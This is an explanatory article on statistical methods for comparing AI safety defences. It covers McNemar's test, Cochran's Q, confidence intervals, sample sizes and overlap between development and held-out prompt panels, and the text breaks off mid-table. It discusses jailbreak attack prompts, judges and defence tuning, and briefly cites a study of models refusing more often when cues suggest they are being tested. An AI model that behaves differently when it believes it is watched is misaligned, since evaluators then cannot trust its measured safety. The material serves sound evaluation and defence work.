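# McNemar's test for comparing AI defences on the same prompts, and checks for overlap between development and held-out panels

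## Two defences, one set of prompts, and two panels

McNemar's test is a statistical test for comparing two sets of yes/no results on the same cases. The American psychologist Quinn McNemar published it in 1947, and medical researchers use it to compare two diagnostic tests on one group of patients. Language model safety researchers get the same kind of data when they try two defences on the same list of prompts and record whether each defence worked on each prompt.

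A *defence* is anything a developer adds to a model to stop unwanted outputs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of harmful requests, divides defences into system-level and model-level. System-level defences, such as filters on inputs and outputs, do not change the model. Model-level defences change how the model behaves, for example through safety training or a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message). Teams also compare *protocols*, which are fixed procedures for running a model on a prompt, such as a prompting scheme, a software scaffold around the model, or a chain of checks. The same statistics apply to defences and protocols.

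To compare defence A with defence B, a team sends the same attack prompts to the model twice, once under each defence. An attack prompt is meant to draw out an output that the defence should prevent. Some state the harmful request plainly, and others wrap it in a jailbreak, a trick meant to get past the model's refusals. A *judge* then labels every output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a response and its prompt and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The judge can be a person, a simple search for certain phrases, or a second language model. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack prompts that the judge marks 1, so a lower rate is better.

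Judges make mistakes. The classifier that Mazeika and colleagues built for final scoring agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. A fair comparison requires at least the same judge and criteria for both defences, and one verdict for each prompt under each defence. Language models often answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so the team either makes the model deterministic, as Mazeika and colleagues do, or decides in advance how to combine several runs into one verdict.

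### The paired table

Suppose a team runs 200 attack prompts. The attack succeeds on 40 of them under defence A and on 28 under defence B, which gives attack success rates of 20% and 14%. Each prompt has produced a pair of outcomes, and there are only four possible pairs:

| | Attack succeeds under B | Attack fails under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds under A** | 22 | b = 18 | 40 |
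| **Attack fails under A** | c = 6 | 154 | 160 |
| **Total** | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Both defences failed on 22 prompts and held on 154. These 176 prompts are *concordant pairs*, meaning that the two defences had the same outcome. The other 24 are *discordant pairs*. The attack succeeded only against A on 18 of them and only against B on 6. The two discordant counts are traditionally called b and c, though authors differ on which count each letter stands for. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two language models on Yiddish text, uses b for the items that only the first model got right. In the table above, b is the number of prompts on which only A failed, so a large b is bad for A.

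The whole gap between the defences comes from the discordant pairs. The 22 shared failures add equally to both rates and cancel in the subtraction, which leaves (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points. If a team publishes only the two attack success rates, readers cannot work out b and c. The same totals, 40 and 28 failures, would arise if the defences had no failures in common (b = 40, c = 28) or if A failed on every prompt where B failed (b = 12, c = 0).

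Pairing requires a fixed list of prompts. Mazeika and colleagues think it vital to test a defence against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to that defence, before calling it robust. Tailored attacks give each defence its own list of prompts, so the results can be paired only by the underlying request, if at all. A comparison on a fixed list measures how well two defences handle that kind of prompt, but it is weak evidence of how well they would handle an attacker who studies the defence first.

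### What chance can do

The team wants to know how the defences would do on the many similar prompts it did not write down, not just on these 200. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Another draw of 200 would have given somewhat different counts, and the gap between the defences might have been 2 points, or 9. Three statistical ideas deal with this variation. People often misread all three, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations.

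A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as far from a hypothesis as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. The hypothesis is usually that there is no real difference (the null hypothesis). For the table above, the exact form of McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.023. So if the two defences were equally good, 24 discordant prompts would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6, in either direction, about 2.3% of the time. This is not the probability that the defences are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, but Greenland and colleagues object to treating that cut-off as a border between real and unreal effects.

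The p-value of 0.023 also doesn't show how large the difference is. A *confidence interval* does this by giving a range of values for the true gap that are reasonably compatible with the data. In the example, a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 1.3 to 10.7 percentage points. The 95% describes the method, not this one interval. If researchers computed such intervals repeatedly, with all the assumptions met, 95% of them would contain the true value. B is probably better than A on prompts like these, but the improvement could be trivial or could be half of A's attack success rate.

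*Power* is the probability that the test will give a significant result if there really is a difference of a stated size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which means that one experiment in five would miss a real difference of that size. Power rises with the number of prompts and the size of the difference. Miller recommends working out before the run what difference a given number of questions could detect, since the test may not be worth running. Low power is often the reason a small experiment finds no significant difference, and Greenland and colleagues warn against reading a p-value above 0.05 as proof that there is no effect.

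### Development panels, held-out panels and reduced panels

A *panel* is a fixed set of prompts on which a team scores defences or protocols. Most teams need at least two. They use the *development panel* to train, tune or choose a defence, and keep the *held-out panel* for the final result. The prompts in the held-out panel should not have influenced the defence. Development panels are also called training, validation or tuning sets, and held-out panels are also called test or evaluation sets.

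Tuning a filter shows why the two panels are kept separate. Its designers look at the attacks that got through, add a rule, run the same prompts again and repeat. After a few rounds the filter blocks nearly everything on the development panel. Some of the improvement will carry over to new attacks, but some is specific to those prompts. The development score combines both, so measuring how much carries over requires prompts that were not used in the tuning.

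This can happen without training a model. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026), a project on guardrails for financial advice, left its language models unchanged but still split its scenarios, because the team had repeatedly adjusted prompts and guardrail settings on the same cases. It can also happen without anyone reading the held-out prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even an aggregate score carries information if it repeatedly influences which version a team selects or when the team stops. A team that checks its held-out attack success rate every week and keeps whichever version did best is using the held-out panel as a second development panel.

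NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, lists tuning on the data behind the final result among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in eliciting a model's capabilities. The guidance covers capability tests, not attack tests, but tuning a defence poses much the same problem. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. HarmBench instead holds out most of its requests, with 100 for development and 410 for the final evaluation. It also supplies a separate judge for development, so that nobody optimises against the judge that decides the final score. Held-out prompts alone would not reveal that problem, because a defence tuned to exploit a flaw in the judge will exploit it on new prompts too.

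The strictest way to separate the two panels is to deny developers access to the held-out one. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme at the US standards agency that does this. Most comparisons of defences rely on public benchmarks, where the team has to keep the panels separate itself.

A *reduced panel* is a small panel that a team selects from a larger benchmark so that testing takes fewer responses. It can be used for development or for the final result. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running modern safety benchmarks in full takes on the order of 100,000 responses. Prompt lists grow quickly because each request can be combined with several attacks. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, held out 320 HarmBench requests and expanded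 each one with every applicable jailbreak method. Comparing two defences doubles the number of responses needed.

Each response costs money to generate and to judge. Automated judging can be cheap: *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.014 per judged turn. At that rate, judging 100,000 responses would cost about $1,400. Generation can cost far more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or nearly $2 a run. Human review adds to the cost, because somebody has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has held steady or risen, even though any given level of performance has become much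 cheaper.

Time can limit testing more than money does. Some safety testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a shared connection with usage caps (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Under those conditions, testers may have to choose between a reduced panel and no panel. NAAIMES treats it as an open research question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

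### Two questions that need separate answers

When a team reports that defence B beat defence A on a held-out panel, a reader needs to know whether the difference on these prompts is more than chance would produce, and whether the prompts were new to the defence. McNemar's test addresses only the first question, because its table of pairs doesn't record what the designers of B had already seen.

Suppose 60 of the 200 prompts had also been in B's development panel, including 12 of the 18 on which only A failed and none of the 6 on which only B failed. On the remaining 140 prompts, b and c are both 6, so B has no advantage. The p-value for the full panel is still 0.023, and the arithmetic behind it is still correct. Pairing doesn't prevent this problem, because both defences were tested on the same prompts but only B had been developed with some of them. For B, the panel was no longer a sample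 of the unseen prompts that the team cares about. Greenland and colleagues note that, in general, a very small p-value is not enough to identify which of the assumptions behind it is wrong.

The opposite problem is just as common for a small team. The team might write 20 new prompts, keep them locked away until the last day, and find that b is 3 and c is 1. The prompts are certainly new, but the exact p-value is 0.625, and such a small panel could have missed a large difference between the defences.

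The tools for these two problems are at very different stages of development. McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, gave the formulas for judging a paired difference, and his test, which depends only on b and c, has been standard since. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calls the method classical and the natural choice when two models answer the same prompts and each answer is right or wrong.

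*Split overlap* occurs when the same prompts, or closely related ones, appear in both the development and the held-out panel. It has no test as well established as McNemar's, and there is no single agreed procedure for finding it in reduced panels. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for AI evaluation in general as "only beginning to emerge". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to report how they kept their splits disjoint and managed leakage. HarmBench forbids tuning on requests "semantically identical" to the held-out ones, so someone has to judge whether two differently worded requests mean the same thing.

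Teams therefore combine several practices into their own checks. *Membrane* splits the data by underlying request before generating any attacks, so that no held-out attack is built on a request seen in development. For part of its data, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares the three-word sequences in every pair of items, treats a resemblance of 0.5 or more as a near-duplicate, and keeps each group of near-duplicates on one side of the split. Across all the splits it uses, the paper still found 8 pairs that matched across a boundary, ignoring capital letters and spacing. It discloses these pairs but does not re-run the results without them.

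## The theory: why paired outcomes need McNemar's test

The standard test for comparing two percentages assumes that they come from separate samples, such as two groups of patients who took different drugs. Two defences tested on the same prompts violate that assumption. McNemar wrote his 1947 paper for cases where "the two proportions are not based on independent samples". Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) quote that line in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* and use his test to check whether a language model has lost accuracy after engineers altered it to run more efficiently.

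### What an unpaired test leaves out

Let A and B be the two measured attack success rates. The variance of a measured rate describes how much it would move about if the team kept drawing new prompts of the same kind. The variance of the difference between the two rates is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when the two rates tend to rise and fall together. They usually do, because some attacks are stronger than others. If a draw includes many strong attacks, both rates go up, and the gap between them changes less than either rate does. A test for independent samples adds the two variances and omits the covariance.

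Suppose a team runs a new set of 200 attack prompts, with these results:

| | Attack succeeds under B | Attack fails under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds under A** | 20 | b = 20 | 40 |
| **Attack fails under A** | c = 6 | 154 | 160 |
| **Total** | 26 | 174 | 200 |

The attack success rates are 20% and 13%. If success under A had nothing to do with success under B, about 5 prompts would succeed against both defences (200 × 0.20 × 0.13). The actual number is 20, and the correlation between the two sets of outcomes is 0.55. Including the covariance reduces the standard error of the difference (the square root of its variance) from 3.7 to 2.5 percentage points. The unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.059, which most researchers would report as not significant, while McNemar's test gives about 0.006 for the same data.

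The loss can be larger than this. Kübler and colleagues consider two versions of a model that each answer about half the questions correctly and differ in outcome on 10% of them. Ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

When the correlation is negative, the unpaired test understates the standard error and produces too many false findings. This can happen if A is a filter that catches plainly worded requests and misses disguised ones, and B does the reverse, because the attacks that beat A then tend to fail against B. But the correlation can't be strongly negative when attack success rates are low. If no prompt in the example beat both defences, the correlation would be only −0.19, and the unpaired standard error would be 3.7 points when it should be 4.0. If instead every prompt that beat B also beat A, the unpaired standard error would be about twice the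 correct one. For reasonably good defences, ignoring the pairing mainly makes the test miss real differences.

### Deriving the test

Give each prompt a score of +1 if the attack succeeds only under A, −1 if it succeeds only under B, and 0 if the outcome is the same. The average score is the difference between the two rates, (b − c)/n, where n is the number of prompts. Let P_b and P_c be the long-run probabilities of the two kinds of discordant pair. The variance of one prompt's score is then

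P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)²

This is the covariance formula again with its terms collected. If the defences have equal success rates, P_b equals P_c and the second part disappears. The natural estimate of P_b + P_c is (b + c)/n. Dividing the observed difference by its standard error then gives

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The number of prompts has cancelled out. Squaring z gives the usual form of McNemar's test:

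χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

If there is no real difference, this quantity approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. In the example it is 14²/26, or 7.54, which gives a p-value of about 0.006.

A second derivation uses only the discordant pairs and needs no approximation. If the defences have equal success rates, each of these prompts is as likely to go against A as against B, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of 1/2. This reasoning is much older than McNemar's paper. Laurencelle (2023), in *Pour la différence entre deux proportions jumelées, un nouveau test*, notes that the method is identical to the sign test, which the physician John Arbuthnot was using in 1710.

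Both derivations require a yes/no outcome under each defence and assume that the pairs are independent of one another, though the two outcomes within a pair can be correlated to any degree. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents carry out authorised actions and refuse unauthorised ones, describes how independence could fail if a model adopts a blanket habit of refusing from its system prompt, because its outcomes would then be correlated across scenarios. Pooling the same scenarios across several models also breaks the assumption, because it counts each scenario once per model and makes the p-value too small. Prompts from one template can also produce dependent pairs.

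### Five p-values for one table

Statistical software offers several versions of the test. For the 200 prompts above, they give these results:

| Version | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | (b − c)²/(b + c) = 7.54 | 0.006 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | (\|b − c\| − 1)²/(b + c) = 6.50 | 0.011 |
| Exact | Binomial tail, doubled | 0.009 |
| Mid-p | Exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split | 0.006 |
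| One-sided exact | Binomial tail, not doubled | 0.005 |

The exact test takes its p-value directly from the coin-toss argument. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 20 imaginary problems, where a new method fixes 8 wrong answers and spoils 1 right one. These nine changes are treated as nine coin tosses, which can fall in 512 equally likely ways. One of these has no spoiled answers and nine have exactly one, so the probability of a result at least this favourable is 10/512. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 0.039. The same calculation with 26 tosses gives the 0.009 in the table. If b and c are equal, the p-value is 1.

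The exact test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level with fewer than six discordant pairs, however many prompts the panel contains. Even when five discordant pairs all favour one defence, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

The continuity correction, which Edwards proposed in 1948, adjusts for using a smooth chi-square curve to approximate whole-number counts. It subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c, which brings the p-value close to the exact binomial p-value. The correction made more sense when binomial sums were tedious to work out by hand, but researchers still use it. For example, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies it to 19 language models.

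The exact test counts the full probability of the observed split in each tail. Because splits come in whole numbers, this makes the test stricter than its stated level. Mid-p reduces this strictness by counting only half of that probability in each tail. In the example, the chance of a 20–6 split in that direction is 0.0034, and subtracting it from the exact p-value of 0.0094 gives a mid-p value of about 0.006.

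A one-sided test can detect a difference in only one direction. Kübler and colleagues use one because they only want to know whether a model has become worse. A team could also use one to check whether an update has weakened a defence. It is a poor choice for deciding which of two defences is better. A team that picks the direction after seeing the results halves its p-value without justification.

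The versions of McNemar's test usually agree when the evidence is strong, but they can disagree near the significance cut-off. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had developed a problem and one no longer had it. The chi-square form gives a p-value of 0.034, mid-p 0.039 and the exact test 0.070.

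Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version of the test would find a difference at the 5% level when none existed, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate never exceeded 5%, but it averaged only 2.0%, so the test was far stricter than intended. The corrected chi-square was slightly stricter than that. The plain chi-square exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never went above 5.4%. Mid-p averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Many scenarios had success rates near 0 or 100%, which makes all the tests look stricter than they would in a typical medical study. However, attack success rates are often near zero, so these scenarios matter for defences.

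Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p, or the plain chi-square for researchers who can accept a slight excess of false findings. They advise against the exact and corrected versions "in any situation". Despite this advice, recent language-model papers by Vaccarino and colleagues and Kübler and colleagues use exact tests, as does SudoBench. That choice is defensible because the exact test is guaranteed to keep false findings within the chosen rate when the pairs are independent, while mid-p has only a very good record of doing so. However, the exact test is more likely to miss a real difference. A team should choose which version to use before it sees the results.

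### Same rates, different evidence

The four rows below each describe 200 prompts, with attack success rates of 20% and 13%. They differ only in how often the two defences fail on the same prompts. The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.059 for all four.

| Both attacks succeed | Only under A (b) | Only under B (c) | Neither succeeds | Correlation | Chi-square p-value | 95% interval for the difference |
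|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 14 | 0 | 160 | 0.77 | 0.0002 | 3.5 to 10.5 points |
| 20 | 20 | 6 | 154 | 0.55 | 0.006 | 2.1 to 11.9 points |
| 5 | 35 | 21 | 139 | −0.01 | 0.061 | −0.3 to 14.3 points |
| 0 | 40 | 26 | 134 | −0.19 | 0.085 | −0.9 to 14.9 points |

When only 5 prompts beat both defences, the discordant counts are 35 and 21, and chi-square falls to 14²/56, or 3.5. B is still ahead by 14 prompts, but a lead that large is much more likely by chance in 56 coin tosses than in 26. The p-value is almost the same as the unpaired test's because the correlation is close to zero, which leaves almost no covariance to subtract.

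The same two rates can therefore come with strong or rather weak evidence of a difference, so authors need to publish the outcome for each prompt, or at least b and c.

The number of discordant pairs is not evidence by itself either. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, and each gave a different outcome from the original on about 9% of them. In one version the changes almost balanced, and accuracy rose by 0.04 points (p = 0.60). The other version lost 0.79 points (p = 0.00002). A rule based only on how often outcomes change would have treated the two versions alike.

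### An interval for the difference

The simplest confidence interval for the difference uses the standard error from the derivation above, this time without assuming that the defences are equally good:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

For the main example, this is 7 ± 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.1 to 11.9.

This formula is fine for 200 prompts with a fair number of discordant pairs, but it can fail badly on small panels. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated how often the 95% interval would contain the true difference in 9,100 settings with 10 to 100 pairs. It did so only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst setting. The formula can also give an impossible upper limit, above 100%, as it does when 98 of 100 pairs favour one side and the other 2 are concordant. If there are no discordant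 pairs, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that the defences have been proved identical.

Newcombe recommends several replacements, one of which is simple enough for a spreadsheet. First, compute a Wilson interval for each attack success rate on its own. (The Wilson interval is a standard interval for a single percentage that works well in small samples and stays between 0 and 100%.) Next, let d_A be the distance from A's rate down to its lower limit, and d_B the distance from B's rate up to its upper limit. The lower limit for the difference is then

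(A − B) − √(d_A² − 2φd_A d_B + d_B²)

where φ is the correlation between the paired outcomes, with a small correction when it is positive. The upper limit uses the opposite distances. The expression under the root has the same shape as the variance formula at the start, so a positive correlation again reduces the uncertainty. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for users of that statistical software, sets out the calculation and notes that φ is usually positive in related samples.

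In the settings Newcombe tested, this interval contained the true difference 97% of the time on average and never less than 90%. For the 200-prompt example, it runs from about 2.0 to 12.2 points, almost the same as the interval from the simple formula. With 30 prompts and two or three discordant pairs, the choice of formula would matter.

### What the concordant pairs are for

In the main example, the chi-square statistic does not use 174 of the 200 prompts. The team paid to generate and judge outputs for all 200, so it may reasonably object to a test that leaves out 87% of them. Laurencelle makes this objection more strongly, calling McNemar-type tests obsolete and proposing a replacement that uses every pair.

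The usual reply, that agreement favours neither defence, is right about which defence is better but wrong about how much better it is. An attack that beats both is evidence that the attack is strong, and one that fails against both is weak evidence of anything. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* likewise says that pairs that agree "carry no information about a difference". But the number of these pairs affects the size of the difference. Suppose the team had run 2,000 prompts and still found b = 20 and c = 6. Chi-square would still be 7.54 and the p-value 0.006, but the difference would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 7, with an interval of about 0.2 to 1.2. A team might reasonably switch defences for a 7-point gain but not for a 0.7-point one.

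Tests that use the concordant pairs seem to gain little. Laurencelle's method applies an inverse sine function to each rate to make its distribution closer to normal, then adjusts for the correlation across all four cells. He reports that it is more powerful than McNemar's test, but on the 200-prompt example it gives a p-value of 0.005, against 0.006 for the chi-square form. Fagerland and colleagues also examined an exact test that considers every possible table with the same total number of pairs. It is much harder to compute, and in most of their scenarios it had the same error rate as mid-p.

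Kübler and colleagues go further and recommend removing examples that are unlikely to produce discordant pairs. They show that removing concordant examples leaves the ratio of signal to noise unchanged, so a team can save money without weakening the test. When they ran one model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 had the same outcome every time. They acknowledge that the remaining examples no longer measure ordinary accuracy. If the team in the example dropped all 174 concordant prompts, the gap between the defences would grow from 7 points to 54. A trimmed panel can therefore show which defence is better, but not how much better it would be on the full range of attacks.

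A useful report therefore gives the difference and its interval along with the p-value, b, c and the number of prompts.

### When the test finds no difference

With 35 and 21 discordant pairs, the p-value was 0.061 and the interval ran from −0.3 to 14.3 points. Those data are equally compatible with no difference and with B preventing most of A's failures.

Even a p-value of 1 does not establish equality. For example, two comparisons might each use 200 prompts, with b = 6 and c = 5 in the first and b = 35 and c = 34 in the second. Both have an exact p-value of 1 and a difference of half a percentage point. But the 90% interval for the difference is about −2.2 to 3.2 points in the first, which has 11 discordant pairs, and −6.3 to 7.3 points in the second, which has 69. If a gap of 5 points would matter, only the first comparison rules it out.

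An equivalence test formalises this reasoning. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and the team needs enough evidence to reject it. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, developed such a test for paired outcomes. It checks whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by less than the margin, and with a margin of zero it becomes McNemar's test. At the 5% level, the team can run the test by checking whether one end of a 90% confidence interval for the difference falls short of the margin. To show that neither defence is better by more than the margin, both ends have to fall within it.

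Tango's method also works when there are no discordant pairs, which is common on small panels with strong defences. If two defences have the same outcome on all 20 prompts, the 90% interval is about 12 points either way, so a 10-point difference is still possible. Ruling out a 10-point disadvantage takes at least 25 prompts with identical outcomes. With 200, the interval narrows to about 1.3 points either way. Older formulas are unreliable here. In Tango's simulations with 30 pairs, two of these formulas led to false findings of equivalence nearly 19% of the time in the worst cases, when the intended rate was 5%.

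A team has to base the margin on a judgement about harm. It might accept a margin of 5 points for attacks that produce rude language but reject a margin of 1 point for attacks that produce instructions for a weapon. It also has to set the margin before the run, because almost any result looks like equivalence if the margin is wide enough.

### Three or more defences

Three defences form three pairs, and six form fifteen. Running McNemar's test on every pair makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of runs. He recommends running an overall test first, then pairwise tests corrected for the number of comparisons.

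For yes/no outcomes, the overall test is Cochran's Q, which the statistician William Cochran published in 1950. Its starting hypothesis is that all the defences have the same success rate. For k defences, let X_j be the number of successful attacks under defence j, R_i the number of defences that prompt i beats, and T the total number of successes. Then

Q = (k − 1)(kΣX_j² − T²)/(kT − ΣR_i²)

If the hypothesis is true and the panel is reasonably large, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Prompts that beat every defence, and prompts that beat none, don't affect the numerator or the denominator. With two defences, the formula reduces to (b − c)²/(b + c).

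Suppose the team adds a defence C to the 200-prompt example, and 18 attacks succeed against it. Twelve of those attacks also beat both A and B, four beat A but not B, one beats B but not A, and one beats only C. The three totals are 40, 26 and 18, and Q is 21.3 with two degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.00002. At least one defence differs from the others, but Q doesn't show which. The exact pairwise tests give p-values of 0.00001 for A against C, 0.009 for A against B, and 0.096 for B against C. A Holm correction multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, which gives 0.00003, 0.019 and 0.096. Both B and C are better than A, but the difference between B and C isn't statistically significant.

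*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses this combination to study whether models refuse more often when cues suggest they are being tested. Every model received 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages, each under five cues about the setting. The study applies Cochran's Q to refusals across all five cues and McNemar's test to two pairs, such as a statement that this is a test against a statement that the model is in real use. It applies the Holm correction to the Q tests, 24 each for the harmful and the benign prompts. Naming the important pair in advance, as this study does, is also good practice for comparing defences. It reduces the number of tests that need correcting and prevents a team from building its claim around whichever pair came out best.

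### Graded scores

Some judges rate outputs on a scale instead of marking them as successes or failures. A team could still use McNemar's test by choosing a cut-off, but then an output just over the cut-off counts the same as the worst possible one. The *paired permutation test* uses the full scores.

The test assumes that the defence makes no difference, so the two scores on any prompt could just as easily have come out the other way round. Swapping them reverses the sign of the difference on that prompt. The team adds up the real differences, then calculates the same total for every possible combination of swaps. The p-value is the share of combinations with a total at least as far from zero as the real one.

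For example, suppose a judge rates harm from 0 to 4, and on six prompts A's score minus B's score is 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and −1. The total is 7. Flipping the sign of the zero doesn't change the total, which leaves five prompts and 32 combinations of signs. Three combinations give a total of 7 or more, and three give −7 or less, so the p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19. If the team had only counted which defence did better on each prompt, B would have won 4 to 1, and the exact p-value would be 0.375. Neither result is significant, but the permutation test gives a lower p-value because B's wins were mostly large and its one loss was small.

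Larger panels have too many combinations to list, so software draws several thousand at random. When every score is 0 or 1, the total is b − c and the method becomes the exact McNemar test. Kübler and colleagues found almost identical p-values from the two methods on yes/no scores. On graded scores, their permutation test was better at detecting differences than a cut-off or a count of wins.

Assuming that scores can be swapped freely is stronger than assuming that their averages are equal. Suppose A fails rarely but severely, while B fails often but mildly. Their averages could be equal, but swapping their scores would still change the pattern of results, so the p-value would be only approximate as a test of the averages. Adding up scores also treats a move from 0 to 1 as equal to a move from 3 to 4. A team worried mainly about the top of the scale may be better off using a strict cut-off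 and McNemar's test.

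## Simulations and leaderboard reanalyses: error rates and the number of prompts needed

When Miller published advice on error bars in 2024, developers usually reported language model test scores as single numbers, with the highest in bold. For comparing two models, Miller mainly recommended analysing the difference between their scores on each question, which requires no extra data. The statistics were decades old, but few developers used them. Later researchers have applied the advice to yes/no results, tested it on real leaderboards and extended it to comparisons of many models.

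Miller also gave a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs, and suggested that new tests should have at least 1,000. He based this on an example in which two models' graded scores have a correlation of 0.5 and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. The formula is sound, but the example contains an error. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 727 questions, while 969 is the answer for a correlation of one third. The number needed falls considerably when the models behave more similarly.

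### The sample-size formula

For yes/no results, Kotawala uses a formula that Connor published in 1987:

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

N* is the number of prompts, each run under both defences. δ is the true difference in attack success rates that the team wants to detect, written as a proportion (0.07 for 7 points). σ² is the variance of one prompt's score, which is +1, −1 or 0 as in the derivation of McNemar's test. This variance equals the share of discordant prompts minus δ².

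The two constants set the error rates. An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would be smaller than that half the time. A true difference 0.84 standard errors larger raises the chance of a significant result to 80%. The standard error is σ/√N, so δ must be 2.80σ/√N, and solving for N gives the formula.

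In the 200-prompt example, 13% of the prompts were discordant and the difference was 7 points. That makes σ² about 0.125 and N* about 200. With separate prompts for each defence, σ² would be the sum of the two rates' variances, 0.273, and the team would need about 438 prompts per defence. Pairing cuts the number of responses from about 876 to about 400.

The table gives N* for other cases, rounded:

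| Share of prompts discordant | 2-point difference | 5-point difference | 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 150 | Impossible |
| 13% | 2,540 | 400 | 95 |
| 30% | 5,870 | 930 | 230 |

One cell in the table is impossible because the difference between two defences can't be larger than the share of prompts on which they differ. In most of the table, detecting a difference half as large takes at least four times as many prompts.

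The team has to estimate the discordant share before the run, most obviously from a trial on the development panel. Without a trial, the team can use the rule of thumb in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, that σ² is roughly p(1 − p), where p is one model's success rate. For rates of 20% and 13%, this gives 0.16 and 0.11, one above and one below the true value of 0.125. Wang checked the rule only on tests of correctness, such as coding and mathematics. Two defences that differ in a single filter rule would probably agree far more often than Wang's rule implies.

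### When a panel is too small

When the panel size is fixed, as it often is, rearranging the formula gives the smallest detectable difference, 2.80σ/√N. For 50 prompts with 13% discordant, this is about 14 points. The difference can't exceed 13 points at that level of disagreement, so a panel of 50 can't reliably detect any difference. Even if every discordant prompt favoured B, the exact test would be significant only about 65% of the time.

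The other 35% of such panels would contain fewer than the six discordant prompts that the two-sided exact test needs for a significant result. At 13% discordant, a 20-prompt panel has about a 4% chance of containing at least six discordant prompts. It takes about 60 prompts to raise that chance to 80%.

*SudoBench* shows this limit in practice. It tests ten models on three kinds of attack, with 45 pairs of scenarios for each kind. For each model and kind of attack, it compares three ways of telling the model who has authorised what with a baseline that gives no such information, which makes 90 McNemar tests. Of these, 27 were not significant, and 20 of the 27 had five or fewer discordant pairs. The paper calls such results "statistically uninformative". That is true of the p-values, but the confidence intervals can still rule out large gains. Where only two of the 45 outcomes changed, both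 for the better, the interval ran from 0 to about 11 points, which rules out the gains of 40 points or more that were common elsewhere in the benchmark.

More discordant pairs make a significant result possible, but they also add noise. With 45 pairs of scenarios, *SudoBench* puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at 18.5 points if 10 pairs are discordant, 26.6 points if 20 are, and 42.4 points if all 45 are.

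### Do the tests and the formula work?

Kotawala simulated five versions of the paired test on 500 questions, with 1,500 trials in each of five settings. The fifth version was a *bootstrap*, which redraws the questions at random many times, allowing the same question to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the difference each time. The difference counts as significant if the middle 95% of the results excludes zero.

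| Version | Largest departure from a 5% false-positive rate | Median power (target 80%) | Largest departure from target power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.9 points | 79% | 5.3 points |
| Mid-p | 0.8 points | 79% | 5.9 points |
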